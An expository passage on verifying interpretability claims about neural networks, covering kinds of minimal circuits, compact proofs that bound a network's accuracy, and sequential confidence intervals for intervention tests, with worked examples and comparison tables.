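Researchers usually want the smallest circuit, assuming that smaller circuits are easier to understand. Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to distinguish four senses of "smallest". The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines six components by "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = (x₁ exclusive-or x₂), and v₆ = 0. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the output is always x₂.

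| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Some component is essential | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No correct circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit consisting of v₂ and v₄ and the circuit consisting of v₁ both compute the output exactly, but they share no components. So even if a circuit is minimal in the strict sense that no group of its components can be removed, the network may not rely on those components alone. Someone who found v₂ and v₄ first could wrongly conclude that v₁ plays no part.

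Removing components one at a time can stop too early, as it would at v₁, v₂, v₃, where removing v₂ alone breaks the circuit but removing v₂ and v₃ together doesn't. If adding components to a correct circuit always leaves it correct, this can't happen, and one pass through the components gives a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring both kinds of agreement at once guarantees this, provided that the region for the left-out neurons includes the input region and that any mixture of neuron values from the region also counts as possible.

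To find the smallest circuit, they look for small groups of components whose removal breaks the full network. Any correct circuit must contain at least one member of each group, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest set that does. On the digit network, some circuits from the simple search reached this limit, which proves that they were as small as possible.

### Paying for what the description leaves out

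Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a description to prove that the whole network's accuracy is at least some number. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a researcher turns the explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and returns a worst-case limit on performance.

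One program for bounding a network's accuracy runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. The result is exact and requires no explanation of how the network works, but the running time is proportional to the number of inputs. If the task is to find the largest of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are about 17 million inputs. A compact proof uses an explanation of the network to handle many inputs at once, but whatever the explanation leaves out lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

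Suppose a network is given two digits and must name the larger, and it always names one of the two. The explanation says that the larger digit's score leads by the difference between the digits. The unexplained rest of the network can change this lead by at most 2.5. The network must then be right whenever the digits differ by 3 or more, and it can't be wrong when they are equal. This covers 66 of the 100 possible pairs, so the proof guarantees 66% accuracy, even if the network is always right. If we could prove that the rest changes the lead by at most 0.5, the guarantee would be 100%.

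If the bound on the gap between an explanation and the network is proved, a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee rather than a false one. This is an advantage over descriptions supported by experiments.

Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. They wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points and with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations led to tighter limits. This suggests a way to test an explanation without relying on anyone's judgement of whether it looks right, though the evidence comes from only one simple task. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later extended the approach to networks that compute group operations, such as modular addition.

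The main obstacle they report is that errors with no structure to exploit add up. Suppose ten parts of the digit network each have an unexplained remainder that can change the lead by up to 0.5. If the remainders behaved like independent noise, they would mostly cancel, and together they would typically change the lead by less than 1.6. But a proof can't rely on this without a reason, so it has to cover the case where all ten push the same way and change the lead by 5. The guarantee then falls to 30%. Larger networks have more parts, and so more errors to add up.

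### Testing causal claims while watching the results

Most evidence for circuits and causal models comes from interventions, and researchers usually report one average over a few thousand of them. They tend to look at the results as they arrive, run more tests where something seems wrong, and stop when the results seem clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the number of tests was fixed beforehand. A researcher who recomputes it after every batch and stops at the first favourable result has many chances to be misled.

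In the method of *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), the researcher first states the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1 for each test, such as whether the network and the description agree. The method then gives confidence intervals for the average score over those distributions. These intervals remain valid however often the researcher checks the results.

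With n tests fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true average within √(ln(2/δ)/2n) of the observed one, where δ is the accepted risk of error. For 3,000 tests and a 5% risk, this is 2.5 percentage points. To allow for constant checking, Asiaee divides δ over all possible stopping points, giving stopping point n a share of 6δ/(π²n²), so that the shares add up to δ. Dividing the risk this way widens the interval to 5.8 points on either side after 3,000 tests.

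A second version gets much narrower intervals by treating the test as a series of bets. For each possible value m of the true average, a gambler starts with capital 1. After each score B, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is a bet fixed before the score is known. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty. We can therefore rule out any m for which the capital reaches 20.

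Suppose a description never disagrees with the network, and we want to rule out a disagreement rate of 10%. With the largest bet that Asiaee allows, λ = −½, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05, so the capital passes 20 after 62 tests. A sample of fixed size would need only 29 tests, so being able to check the results at any time roughly doubles the number required. In Asiaee's experiments, certifying at least 90% agreement between a network and an unreduced copy of itself took 64 tests, compared with 889 for the Hoeffding version.

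The other experiments on this digit-reading network reduced its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 in several ways. Each test swapped some of the remaining units' values between two images, in both the original and the reduced network, and compared the two networks' answers.

| How the layer was reduced | Agreement, one unit in ten swapped | Agreement, half the units swapped | Tests to certify 90% with one in ten swapped, Hoeffding | The same, betting |
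|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the units that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units with fitted maps | 98.4% | 55.9% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Drop units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% | 3,549 | 249 |

The same reduced network agrees with the original on either 99% or 69% of tests, depending only on how many units each test swaps. A claim that a description is "99% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the interventions used to test it. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several kinds of intervention, some mild and some severe.

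Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, on the task of naming the person who receives an object. Each test copied the circuit's values from a normal prompt into a run on an altered one and measured how much of the normal behaviour returned. Circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% on average. Certifying an average recovery of at least 90% took 102 tests for the 13-head circuit and 110 for the 3-head circuit. An average recovery of 95% could still mean no recovery on one prompt in twenty. The scores are also too similar to determine which circuit the model relies on.

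The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. The researcher mixes them with ordinary ones and gives the over-represented cases less weight, so the average still reflects the original distribution. This didn't save tests in the matched comparisons. Ordinary random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to confirm that one reduced network had low agreement, while the version that learned from earlier failures needed 118. That version was slower still at certifying high agreement.

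Asiaee separates estimating a score from asking whether the score measures the right thing. The intervals solve only the estimation problem, so if a flexible map makes a false algorithm fit every swap, the method will certify the fit.

### How far each method reaches

| Method | What it limits | Inputs it covers | Largest network in these experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of answers | How often the answers differ | The sampled distribution, at a stated confidence | Any network we can run |
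| The four axioms | How often a step or an answer differs | The sampled distribution, at a stated confidence | A two-layer transformer |
| Circuits with proofs | The largest difference in a score | Every point in small regions around chosen inputs | An image classifier with 72 filters |
| Compact proofs | Accuracy, from below | The whole stated distribution | Small transformers on the largest-of-K task |
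| Sequential tests | An average score under interventions | The sampled inputs and interventions, at a stated confidence | GPT-2 Small |

If the token t again appears in one input in 100,000, sampling will probably miss it, and so will the axioms and sequential tests, because they draw their inputs the same way. A proof over regions around sentences without t doesn't cover sentences that contain it. A compact proof does cover them, but a network guaranteed to be 99.9% accurate could still be wrong on every one. To show that it gets any of them right, the guaranteed accuracy would have to exceed 99.999%. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, and a model that reads t in ordinary text is likely to be much larger than any in the rows with proofs.
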